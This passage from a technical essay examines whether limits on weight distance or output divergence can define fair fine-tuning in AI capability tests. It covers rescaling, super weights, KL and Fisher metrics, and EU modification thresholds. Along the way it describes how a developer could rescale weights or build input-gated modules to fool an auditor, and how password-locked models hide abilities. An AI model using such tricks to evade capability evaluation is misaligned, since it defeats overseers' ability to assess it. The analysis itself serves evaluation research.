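
After this change, every matrix in the model is λ times its old size. If we give a second model with the same architecture the same enlarged scales and shrink its matrices to match, the distance between the two models is proportional to λ. This requires no condition on signs. For any ε, an untrained model of this kind therefore has a copy that produces the same gibberish and lies within ε of a model that plays chess as well as the architecture allows.

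### Adding distance on purpose

At least one group of researchers deliberately moves weights away from the original. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) study unlearning as a way to protect privacy, for instance when a company has to make a trained model forget the data of someone who asked for it to be deleted. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights. An attacker who has the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other, and the difference contains enough information about the forgotten example to help reconstruct it.

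The defence is to bury this difference under movement that has nothing to do with forgetting. WARP minimises

> Σ ‖gradient on each forgotten example‖² − β · ‖θ − θ_original‖²

on condition that the loss on the remaining data rises by no more than a small tolerance. The L2-SP penalty described earlier adds the squared distance from the starting point, to keep the weights close. WARP subtracts it, so the optimization favours moving away. The main version preserves predictions only approximately, and only on the data that the model should still remember. A second version uses unit-by-unit rescaling, which is exact for ReLU networks.

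Maheri and colleagues added the main version to six unlearning methods for image classifiers. Test accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points and rose slightly for three of the six methods. For every method, an attacker with both sets of weights found it harder to tell forgotten examples from ones the model had never seen.

A large weight distance therefore takes little effort to produce. Siddiqui and colleagues used L2 distance to predict whether classifiers would recover forgotten examples. A developer who knew that an auditor was relying on such a test could use the rescaling version of WARP to increase the distance without making the model forget anything more.

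### One weight that matters more than 7,000 others

Weight distance can also fail in the opposite direction, when a very small change to the weights transforms the behaviour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in Llama-7B, out of about 7 billion, whose removal ruins the model. Setting it to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent, but without the weight its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

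As a comparison, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of those weights are individually larger than the super weight, so zeroing all 7,000 must be the larger change in L2 distance, even though it did far less damage than zeroing the super weight.

The super weight has a large effect partly because it sits in an early layer and produces one extremely large internal signal that persists through all the later layers. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the signal manually, they recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy.

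Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions published in the earlier work. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest.

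Super weights are strong evidence that a small weight distance does not imply a small change in behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence against the capability criterion. Restoring one weight in the ruined copy of Llama-7B makes it fluent again, so under the criterion the ruined copy counts as a model that can write English. That seems right, since the other 7 billion weights still hold everything it learned.

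### Judging only the weights as released

Defenders of weight distance can reply that a developer releases one set of weights and the evaluator can measure every distance from there, so nobody has to test lopsided copies. Ordinary training also doesn't seem to produce extreme imbalances. Kim checked eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired matrices. The norms within a pair therefore differ by about 30 per cent at most, far less than the gap between 10 and 0.1.

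But released weights have often been through software that rescales them. Kim points to common compression methods that even out the range of weights in neighbouring layers, or shift scale from the internal signals into the weight matrices. These steps don't change the function, yet the test could give different results for the original model and the rescaled one. A developer who knew about the test could also pick a convenient scaling, and nobody could tell from the outputs. In the two-weight network, the balanced setting (1, 1) is the furthest from the target, so a developer would balance the weights to make the model look incapable, and a critic would unbalance them to make it look dangerous.

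Accepting the reply also means giving up the requirement that networks that behave identically get the same verdict. An exception to that requirement was plausible for the network that contains a complete chess-playing part but multiplies its signal by zero. The network it was compared with behaves identically but has no such part, and that real difference could justify a different verdict. Rescaled copies don't qualify for this exception, because they have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in their units of measurement.

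### Measuring the relative change in each layer

Another repair is to divide the change in each layer by that layer's norm. In the two-weight network, where each weight is its own layer, doubling the product then takes a 41 per cent increase in both weights, whether the start is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Shrinking all the matrices in a Llama-style model can't lower this relative distance either. The layers have to stay separate, because dividing by the norm of all the weights together gives 41 per cent from (1, 1) but 1 per cent from (10, 0.1).

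Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, corrected flatness measures in the same way, by multiplying the curvature of the loss by the layer's squared norm. After they rescaled the layers of small image classifiers by random factors between 5 and 25, the usual flatness measures correlated only very weakly with performance on new data, while the corrected measure was unaffected. But they note that the corrected measure can still change if someone rescales individual units by different factors.

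Relative weight distance has the same problem. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). The smallest change that doubles its response to negative inputs is to multiply both of the second unit's weights by √2, which changes each layer by 29 per cent of its norm. Rescaling only the first unit, so that the input weights are (100, −1) and the output weights are (0.01, 1), leaves the function the same. But changing −1 to −2 now doubles that response, and this is a change of only 1 per cent of the first layer's norm.

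With more units, this brings back the trivialization problem in full. In a two-layer network with n hidden units, we can multiply unit 1's input weights by a huge factor and divide its output weights by the same factor, then do the opposite to unit 2. Unit 1 then accounts for nearly all of the first layer's norm, and unit 2 for nearly all of the second's. Zeroing unit 1's tiny output weights and unit 2's tiny input weights switches both units off. Even if we also give the other n − 2 units any weights we like, the total change is tiny relative to the layers' norms. The cap therefore allows every function that n − 2 units can compute, however many outputs the network has.

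An evaluator could go further and measure each weight's change as a fraction of that weight. Rescaling of any kind leaves this fraction the same, because it multiplies the old and new values by the same factor. But this measure would rule out any change to a weight of exactly zero, and rotation would now affect the result because it mixes the weights together. More thorough repairs replace Euclidean distance with something like the Fisher metric, or convert every network to a standard form before measuring.

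### Counting only what training can reach

Evaluators get θ′ by gradient training rather than choosing it freely, so perhaps only settings that training reaches should count. But the path of training also depends on the scaling.

In the two-weight network, the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a. Suppose we train the network on one example, with input 1 and correct output 2, using half the squared error as the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step from (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 1.02, while one step from (10, 0.1) raises it from 1 to 2.0002, which is almost exactly correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, the copy that starts at (1, 1) reaches an output of 1.98 after ten steps. The output of the copy that starts at (10, 0.1) jumps to 11 on the first step, and the second step makes b negative. The unit then outputs zero for every positive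 input and its gradient is zero, so further training on this example can't repair it.

Very small steps avoid the crash, but the two copies still move different distances. Training then keeps a² − b² constant, so the balanced copy ends at (√2, √2) and the other ends about 0.1 away from its start at (10, 0.1). Both endpoints are almost exactly the nearest solutions in the earlier table. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts for the size of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount on the first step. A first step of 0.1 still gives the two copies different outputs, 1.21 and 2.02.

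Kim shows how much scaling can matter to gradient-based methods in a real model, though the experiment is about pruning rather than fine-tuning. The model was ELECTRA, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, and the pruning method used gradient size to choose 22 attention heads to remove. Before pruning, two versions that differed only by rescaling made identical predictions, but the method chose different heads for them in four of the 22 cases. After pruning, one version scored 95 per cent and the other 51 per cent, which is about chance.

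Limiting the test to networks that training can reach excludes a lot. No short fine-tuning run will turn a random network into a chess player, however its weights are scaled. But then the limit on data and training steps prevents the trivial result, and the cap on weight distance contributes very little.

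## The case for limiting how far the outputs move, and the problem of choosing reference data

Rescaling a network can't change its output divergence from another network, because output divergence depends only on the two networks' outputs. In the two-weight example, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1 on the input x = 1, and the target network gives 2, so the difference in output is 1 in both cases.

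But a norm for functions requires a measure over the inputs, as *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) explains. The measure sets how much each input counts, and most of the difficulties with output divergence come from choosing it.

Output divergence has some practical advantages too. An evaluator needs only an interface that returns token probabilities, not the weights. The two models can have different architectures, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. A divergence in nats also indicates how easily the models can be told apart, whatever their size, which a percentage change in the weights does not. Suppose two models diverge by 0.027 nats per token, and a reader who can look up both models' probabilities sees 100 tokens written by the first. Starting from even odds on which model wrote them, the reader would typically end up at about 15 to 1 on the right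 one.

### The formula and its variants

Averaged over reference data, the divergence between the original model θ and the fine-tuned model θ′ is

> D(θ, θ′) = (1/N) Σₓ KL( P_θ(· | x) ‖ P_θ′(· | x) )

The sum runs over the N inputs in the reference data, and P_θ(· | x) is the original model's distribution over what comes after input x. Most researchers call the KL divergence "forward" when the original model comes first, as it does here, and "reverse" when the fine-tuned model comes first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) follows this convention, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the version with the fine-tuned model first "forward", so a reported figure is ambiguous unless the formula comes with it.

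Total variation is a simpler alternative that gives the same value in both directions:

> TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event. The table compares the three measures on four changes. The first row repeats the earlier three-token example. In the other rows, the only outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect".

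| Change made by fine-tuning | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rewording (0.7, 0.2, 0.1 becomes 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| Correct answers rise from one in a million to 50% | 0.69 | 6.2 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers fall from 50% to one in a million | 6.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers rise from one in a billion to 1% | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Forward KL is large when the fine-tuned model has stopped doing something the original often did, while reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned model often does something the original almost never did. Reverse KL is more natural for a capability test, because a new ability shows up as answers the original rarely gave. Total variation treats gaining and losing an ability alike.

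The order of the models in the KL divergence also determines which model's answers the evaluator needs. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers, and forward KL averages over the original model's answers, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. An evaluator measuring forward KL can therefore generate one set of answers from the original model and reuse it for every fine-tuned version, while reverse KL requires a new set from each version.

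A limit can apply to single tokens or to whole answers. The divergence over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers written by the first of the two models being compared. Computing it exactly would mean going through every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion answers of just three tokens. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which is about correcting individual facts in a model, therefore averages the divergence over the tokens of existing text.

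As answers get longer, a cap per token becomes more lenient towards a decisive change at a single token, while a cap per answer becomes stricter towards harmless rewording. If fine-tuning changes only the first token of an answer, from one that begins a refusal to one that begins a helpful reply, and this change measures 4.5 nats, the average per token is 0.15 nats for an answer of 30 tokens and 0.0015 for one of 3,000. Mild rewording at every token stays at 0.027 nats per token whatever the length, but its total grows from 0.8 nats for the shorter answer to 81 for the longer one.

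### Comparing the two distances directly

An early test of whether weight distance can stand in for a distance between functions comes from Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*. They worked with image classifiers and used squared differences instead of KL:

> ‖f − g‖² = average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|²

The inputs come from the kind of data the network is meant to handle, not from the set of all possible images.

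In one experiment, a network was trained from three random starting points on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In weight space, the three networks began far apart and moved further apart. In function space, they began at almost the same point, because random networks give roughly the same output on average. They then followed nearly the same path for a while before separating. All three classified every training image correctly, and about half of new images.

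Benjamin and colleagues then measured how far a network moved in weight space and function space during training. The ratio of function change to weight change started high, fell as training went on, and levelled off at about the time the network stopped improving on new images. The two distances from the starting point grew together, although the relation between them kept changing. Between one pass through the data and the next, the distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so the passes that moved the weights furthest tended to change the outputs least. These were small classifiers trained from scratch, and fine-tuning a language model may well behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to check changes in behaviour directly rather than infer them from weight distance.

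In the same experiments, a few hundred images were enough to estimate output distance to within a few per cent. The researchers also used output distance as a limit during training. They taught one network eight tasks in a row while penalising changes to its outputs on 1,024 stored examples from earlier tasks. This network remembered the first task better than one that retrained on the stored examples, and better than one trained with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated effect on the output. It did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, another weight-space method.

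De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of limit. They wanted to change one of a model's answers, such as the one it gives for the capital of Namibia, and leave all its other answers alone. They trained a second network to work out the necessary weight change. One version limited the KL divergence on other questions, and another limited the L2 size of the weight change.

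| Limit during training | Fact-checking: other answers unchanged | Question answering: other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on other questions | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| L2 size of the weight change | 45.1% | 46.7% |

Both versions nearly always managed to change the chosen answer. The gap is large, but the comparison favours the KL limit, since that version was trained on almost exactly the property the test measured. De Cao and colleagues also tried a different weight limit, using ordinary fine-tuning of all layers with a cap on how far any single weight could move. This left 94 to 96 per cent of other answers unchanged, far more than 45 per cent, but in question answering it made the intended change only 81 per cent of the time.

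### The same limit in everyday training

Developers routinely limit output divergence when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then train the language model to maximise

> average reward − β · KL(fine-tuned ‖ original)

The number β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual implementation penalizes each token the model writes by β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the new model and under the original. Summed over the tokens in each answer and averaged over the new model's own answers, these differences equal the reverse KL.

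*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes what the ideal result of such training looks like. The penalised optimum tilts the original distribution towards answers with high rewards:

> new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The tilt multiplies the weight of correct answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model gets a question right one time in a thousand, the optimal model gets it right 96 per cent of the time. If the original gets it right one time in a billion, the optimal model succeeds only about once in 45,000 attempts. An answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero.

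This looks a lot like elicitation. The training makes behaviors that the original model occasionally produced much more common, but barely changes how often the model produces behaviors it almost never showed before. This is one reason Harding and Sharadin could treat the KL penalty as evidence that preference training leaves a model's underlying abilities in place. However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of divergence.

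### Limiting divergence on the target task

The penalty in preference training applies to the same prompts that the model is training on. A capability test could do likewise and cap the divergence on the target task. The cap would then have a precise consequence. If the original model answers correctly with probability p and the fine-tuned one with probability q, the reverse KL between their answers obeys

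> KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) ≥ q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the divergence after sorting all answers into "correct" and "incorrect", and this sorting cannot increase it. The inequality also holds for averages over many questions. If the fine-tuned model gets 90 per cent right and the cap is 2 nats per answer, the original model must have got at least 7.6 per cent right.

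That is a guarantee about the original model that weight distance does not offer. But an evaluator could have learned the same thing by asking the original model each question a few dozen times. Fine-tuning is worth doing only in cases where repeated sampling fails.

A password-locked model is such a case. Without the password, its chance of answering a hard question correctly might be one in a billion. Raising that to 90 per cent takes at least 18.3 nats, so a cap of 2 nats would rule out unlocking the model. Raising the cap to 20 nats doesn't help much, because the weak model that the locked model imitates has the same one-in-a-billion chance. If the imitation is perfect, the two models have identical outputs on the target task, so bringing either to 90 per cent takes the same divergence. No cap on target-task divergence can then allow the change in the model that has the ability and exclude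 it in the one that doesn't.

The two models behave differently on prompts that contain the password. An evaluator who included such prompts in the reference data would see the difference, but would then not need fine-tuning to find the hidden ability.

### Limiting divergence everywhere else

The alternative is to leave the target task out of the reference data and cap the divergence on everything else. De Cao and colleagues did this when they exempted the question they were editing from the KL limit. This is clearly right for an editing method, which should change one thing and leave the rest alone, but in a capability test it excludes the behaviour where the new ability would show.

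Suppose a language model gains a module that works out a strong move whenever the prompt contains a chess position, and the model prints that move. On all other text, the module adds zero to the model's internal signals, so the outputs are unchanged. If the reference data contain no chess positions, the measured divergence is zero, and any cap on divergence will allow the change even though the model has learned chess.

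The starting model makes no difference. It could be one that was never trained on chess, or an untrained one that produces gibberish and, after the modification, still does so on everything except chess. The trivialization problem therefore recurs, even without rescaling.

The criterion compares networks with the same architecture, but it can still apply to the added module because a network with spare units can hold such a module within its existing architecture. Training can set a ReLU unit's threshold so high that only a very specific pattern activates it.

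Changes that have no effect on a chosen set of inputs also occur in practice. *Moir* (2026) describes a method for editing facts called AlphaEdit, which restricts the change in a weight matrix to directions that the knowledge to be preserved doesn't use. Suppose a layer receives 4,096 numbers, and its inputs from all the reference data lie within 3,000 dimensions. A change to the matrix that acts only on the remaining 1,096 dimensions doesn't alter the layer's output on the reference data, but it can alter the output in any way for an input that uses those other dimensions.

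*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives some evidence that a network's weights can change in ways that leave its outputs on ordinary data the same but alter its outputs on other inputs. In experiments with small networks trained on handwritten digits, images of digits were not enough to determine the weights, while a large sample of random inputs was.

### Whether such modules exist in practice

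Several recent systems use adapters that switch on for particular purposes, and they resemble the chess module to different degrees. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices.

The closest match is an IBM adapter that Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activated LoRA*. It is a version of LoRA that applies only from the point where a short invocation sequence appears in the text. They prove that all the model's internal states before that point are identical to the base model's. On text without the sequence, the model with the adapter therefore has exactly zero divergence from the base model, whatever the adapter has learned.

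Greenewald and colleagues designed it for speed. A program can switch to an adapter in the middle of a long conversation, for instance to check whether an answer is faithful to a source document, without reprocessing the conversation. The adapters did about as well as ordinary LoRA on the tasks the researchers tested. Unlike with the chess module, the surrounding software normally inserts the invocation sequence, so the model doesn't have to recognise the subject by itself. A few lines of code that insert the sequence whenever a chess position appears would make the whole system behave like the example.

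*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) is a similar but less clear-cut case. It identifies skills that an AI agent lacks, such as checking preconditions before acting, and trains a separate adapter for each. A small gate then picks one adapter for every token. Because the gate has no option to use no adapter, text that needs none of the new skills still passes through one, and the model's outputs on that text will generally change at least a little.

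Ordinary LoRA adapters fall in between. An adapter has no effect on an input that its first thin matrix maps to zero. *LoRAtorio* (2025) argues from this that adapters barely affect inputs unlike those they were trained on, and uses the similarity between the outputs with and without an adapter to judge whether the adapter is relevant to an input. The effect on unfamiliar inputs is small but not zero, and its size depends on how much they have in common with the training inputs.

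### Diluting the target task

An evaluator may use a broad sample of text that includes the target task. A large change on rare inputs then barely affects the average, as in the chemistry example. If the fine-tuned model diverges by 5 nats on 0.1 per cent of the inputs, the average is 0.005 nats, less than a fifth of the 0.027 nats that come from a mild change of wording on every input.

Under a cap of 0.01 nats, a model that has gone from very poor to competent at the target task would therefore pass, while one that has only become slightly chattier would fail. The evaluator's choice of reference data determines the share s on which the model diverges. If the divergence is K nats on that share and zero on the rest, the model stays within a cap of ε whenever s × K is at most ε. With a cap of 0.01 nats, a divergence of 5 nats passes at any share up to 0.2 per cent, and the 18.3 nats needed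 to unlock the model above pass at about 0.05 per cent.

A small sample can also miss the target task by chance. The few hundred examples that were enough for Benjamin and colleagues give a good estimate of the average over common inputs, but if one input in a thousand belongs to the target task, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none.

### Possible repairs

Using the largest divergence on any reference input, instead of the average, would prevent dilution. A change of 5 nats would then count as 5 nats however rare it is. But we would still have to choose whether the reference data include the target task. If they do, the cap blocks unlocking a password-locked model, and if they don't, the chess module still scores zero. Taking the maximum over all possible prompts would remove that choice, but nobody can compute it. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts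 of 20 tokens, and even trivial fine-tuning probably changes the output completely on some odd strings among them.

The KL divergence for a single prompt is also an average, taken over possible answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a limit on the reverse KL does not guarantee a limit on the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. In the last row of the table above, correct answers become ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Their probability is still only one per cent, but an evaluator who allows 100 attempts per question would see at least one success 63 per cent of the time.

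Capping the ratio itself would close this gap. If no answer may become more than 1,000 times as likely as before, a one-in-a-billion answer can rise to at most one in a million. The cap would also keep the locked model locked.

Broader reference data are better than narrow ones. Some editing methods use very narrow data. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes one that limits the divergence on a single prompt, the subject of the edited fact followed by "is a". For an edit about Namibia, the limit would apply only to how the model continues "Namibia is a". At the other extreme, a sample of the whole web would contain some chess, but so little that averaging would severely dilute any change there. An evaluator could instead give each topic equal weight. With 100 topics, a divergence of 5 nats on one of them would raise the average by 0.05 nats, and with 1,000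 topics by 0.005. The result then depends on how finely the evaluator divides up human knowledge, and no division is obviously right.

A more promising approach is to set two limits on how far the outputs move, a generous one on the target task and a strict one on everything else. This would exclude fine-tuning that turns a general model into a different one, and it would allow fine-tuning that unlocks a password-locked model if the generous limit were high enough. But it would also allow the chess module. The two limits can show that a change was confined to one subject, but not whether it revealed an ability or added one.

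Defenders of the strict limit can reply that training rarely builds a perfect gate by accident. Teaching a model a lot about one subject may disturb its answers on others, and the size of the disturbance might indicate how much it has learned. Shenfeld and colleagues provide some support for such a link, having found that divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones. But the bounded criterion depends only on whether *some* setting within the cap passes the test, and a gated setting does. To use the reply, an evaluator would have to name a training method and count only the models it produces. The reply would also fail if a developer trained a gate on purpose.

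### When a modified model counts as a new one

European regulators face a version of the same problem. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and many companies fine-tune models that someone else built. A company that changes such a model enough becomes the provider of a new model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

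Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This standard concerns behaviour, but the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

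In October 2025, the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published a set of outside studies on the Act, which do not represent the Commission's position. One of them, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), takes the behavioural approach and proposes two direct ways to measure a change in behaviour.

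The first compares capability profiles. Evaluators rate the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences between the ratings. The second compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA:

> CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. A score of 1 means both models always put all their probability on the same option, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

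The two measures can disagree. A modified model might give different answers to many questions but still get the same proportion right at every level of difficulty, so its profile doesn't change. Or it might improve a great deal on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before, so its profile changes more than its CAPA score does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also face the problem of choosing reference data. They warn that CAPA depends strongly on the choice of benchmarks, and say it would require either a narrow set of tasks, which wouldn't represent the model's overall behaviour, or an impractically large one. They therefore prefer capability profiles. However, a profile can miss a narrow change, so a model that had improved only at a few specific tasks, such as chess, would not count as new. They set no threshold for either measure, because they regard that as a policy decision.

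They also discuss proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation and the size of the weight update, but think researchers would first have to test how well these predict changes in behaviour. They add that giving a model new skills is much harder than removing old ones, so the same amount of modification can mean different things depending on whether it adds or removes skills.

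The one-third test doesn't require choosing benchmarks, and rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. But its result can differ greatly from any measure of behaviour. Full fine-tuning of a model on 10 million tokens uses about 1/200,000 of the original computation if the model was first trained on 2 trillion. If that were enough to unlock a password-locked model, the model's answers on the target task would change almost completely, but the company that fine-tuned it would still be far below the threshold.

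*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a lower figure for a related purpose, deciding when fine-tuning should count towards the computation threshold in a 2023 US executive order. It recommends counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of the computation used in the original training, on the grounds that performance rises by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, at around 14.4 per cent. Either figure may be a sensible way to decide which companies have to report to a regulator. Both would be far too loose as a cap in a capability test, because 15 per cent of the computation used to train a large language model is more than enough to teach it chess.

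## Distances built to ignore changes that leave behaviour alone

Euclidean distance fails on rescaled networks because it treats a change of 0.1 in any weight as equally large, however much the output depends on that weight. That may be a reason to use a different distance between weights rather than to stop measuring weights. Researchers have built distances that scale each weight change by its effect on the output, and distances that treat all weight settings that compute the same function as identical. An evaluator could also convert every network to a standard form and then use Euclidean distance.

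### The Fisher metric

The Fisher metric is what remains of the KL divergence when the weights move only slightly. Take one input, and let P_θ(y) be the probability that the model gives the output y. Let g be the gradient of ln P_θ(y), which lists how fast this log-probability changes as each weight moves, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small step δ in the weights,

> ln P_θ+δ(y) ≈ ln P_θ(y) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

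The forward KL divergence is the average of ln P_θ(y) − ln P_θ+δ(y) over outputs that the original model produces. Writing E for that average gives

> KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[H]δ

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating this fact once shows that E[g] is zero, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it again shows that −E[H] equals E[ggᵀ]. With F as the name for E[ggᵀ], the result is

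> KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. A diagonal entry gives the average squared effect of one weight on the log-probability of the model's own outputs. An off-diagonal entry shows whether two weights tend to reinforce or cancel each other's effects. With many reference inputs, F is the average of the tables for each input. The Fisher length of a small step δ is √(δᵀFδ), so the divergence is half the squared length.

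In the earlier three-token example, the approximation gives 0.032 nats, while the true values are 0.027 for forward KL and 0.029 for reverse KL. When the shift is a tenth as large, the approximation's error for forward KL falls from about 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

To apply the metric to the two-weight network f(x) = a · max(0, bx), suppose its output follows a bell curve with mean f(x) and variance 1, and that the only reference input is x = 1. The mean is then ab, whose gradient is (b, a), and F has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). The squared length of a small step is

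> δᵀFδ = (b·δₐ + a·δ_b)²

The bracket is the change in ab. To measure a longer path, we divide it into small steps, recompute F at each point and add up the lengths. Any path along which ab rises steadily from 1 to 2 has length 1, so the distance to the doubled function is 1 from both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The path between these two settings along the curve ab = 1 has length zero.

### Symmetry and changes of coordinates

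The Fisher length also stays the same when somebody describes the weights in new coordinates. Suppose ψ replaces θ, and J is the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. A small step δ becomes Jδ. By the chain rule, the gradient g becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀg, so F becomes (J⁻¹)ᵀFJ⁻¹. The squared length in the new coordinates is

> (Jδ)ᵀ (J⁻¹)ᵀ F J⁻¹ (Jδ) = δᵀFδ

For example, recording b in thousandths makes every step in b 1,000 times larger and the matching diagonal entry of F a million times smaller, and the two changes cancel once the step is squared.

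Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that any metric gives the same distances after reparametrization if you transform it properly. This includes Euclidean distance, but its matrix is the identity, so people usually leave it out of the formula and then forget to transform it. One of the paper's examples is weight normalization, which stores a list of weights as a length and a direction, much like polar coordinates. A turn of 0.01 radians moves the weights by 0.05 at length 5 and by 5 at length 500. Anyone who treats the length and the angle as plain coordinates will get the wrong Euclidean distance because they haven't transformed the matrix.

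This doesn't answer the rescaling objection, because rescaling in that objection is a symmetry rather than a change of coordinates. A change of coordinates gives one network two descriptions, each with its own formula for the function, whereas a symmetry relates two different points in the same space at which one formula gives the same function. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two such points, and the Euclidean metric is the same at both. Kristiadi and colleagues draw this distinction and leave symmetry to future work.

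If a developer rescaled a model and published the scaling factors, an evaluator could transform the Euclidean metric to match. At (10, 0.1), the evaluator would divide changes in a by 10 and multiply changes in b by 10, which brings the distance back to 0.586, the same as from (1, 1). But this correction depends on how the model reached its weights. If training had led straight to (10, 0.1), there would be no factors to publish, and the distance from the same weights would be 0.100. The Fisher metric avoids this problem because the evaluator computes F at each point from the model's outputs there.

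Petzka and colleagues also found a flatness measure that, unlike their layer-by-layer correction, doesn't change when single units are rescaled. For each unit, the measure is wᵀHw, where w is the unit's incoming weights and H is now the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying w by λ divides H by λ², so wᵀHw stays the same.

### What the diagonal leaves out

A model with 7 billion weights has an F with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods usually keep only a small part of it. Elastic weight consolidation, mentioned earlier, keeps the diagonal. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

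> (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, warn that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break the invariance. In the two-weight network, a small step along the curve of identical functions, from (1, 1) to about (1.01, 0.99), has a Fisher length of almost exactly zero, because the off-diagonal entries make the rise in a and the fall in b cancel. Without those entries, the same step has a length of 0.014. Keeping one block per layer wouldn't help here, since a and b are in different layers.

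Lengths measured with the diagonal alone are still unaffected by rescaling. Multiplying a weight by 10 divides its diagonal entry by 100, so a step ten times larger has the same length. The distance to the doubled function is therefore still the same from (1, 1) as from (10, 0.1), although it is no longer 1.

Rotation is a worse problem for the diagonal approximation. Suppose a network turns the input 1 into two hidden numbers, v = (1, 0), and multiplies them by output weights u = (1, 0). Raising the first entry of v by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and both the full and the diagonal length are 0.1. Now rotate the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees, so that u and v are both (0.71, 0.71) and the same step is (0.071, 0.071). The output still rises by 0.1 and the full length is still 0.1, but the diagonal length drops to 0.071. With 4,096 hidden numbers, a rotation that spreads the signal evenly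 over all of them divides the diagonal length by 64. This case is extreme, since real models don't start with everything on one axis, but a developer can choose the rotation. Rotation leaves the full Euclidean norm unchanged, so for this transformation the diagonal approximation is a worse test than the Euclidean norm.

### Distance between classes of identical networks

Roy and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, which merges all weight settings that give the same function into one point. They place two settings in the same class if a smooth path connects them along which the outputs on a chosen dataset never change. In the two-weight network with x = 1, the classes with positive weights are curves of constant ab, such as ab = 1 and ab = 2.

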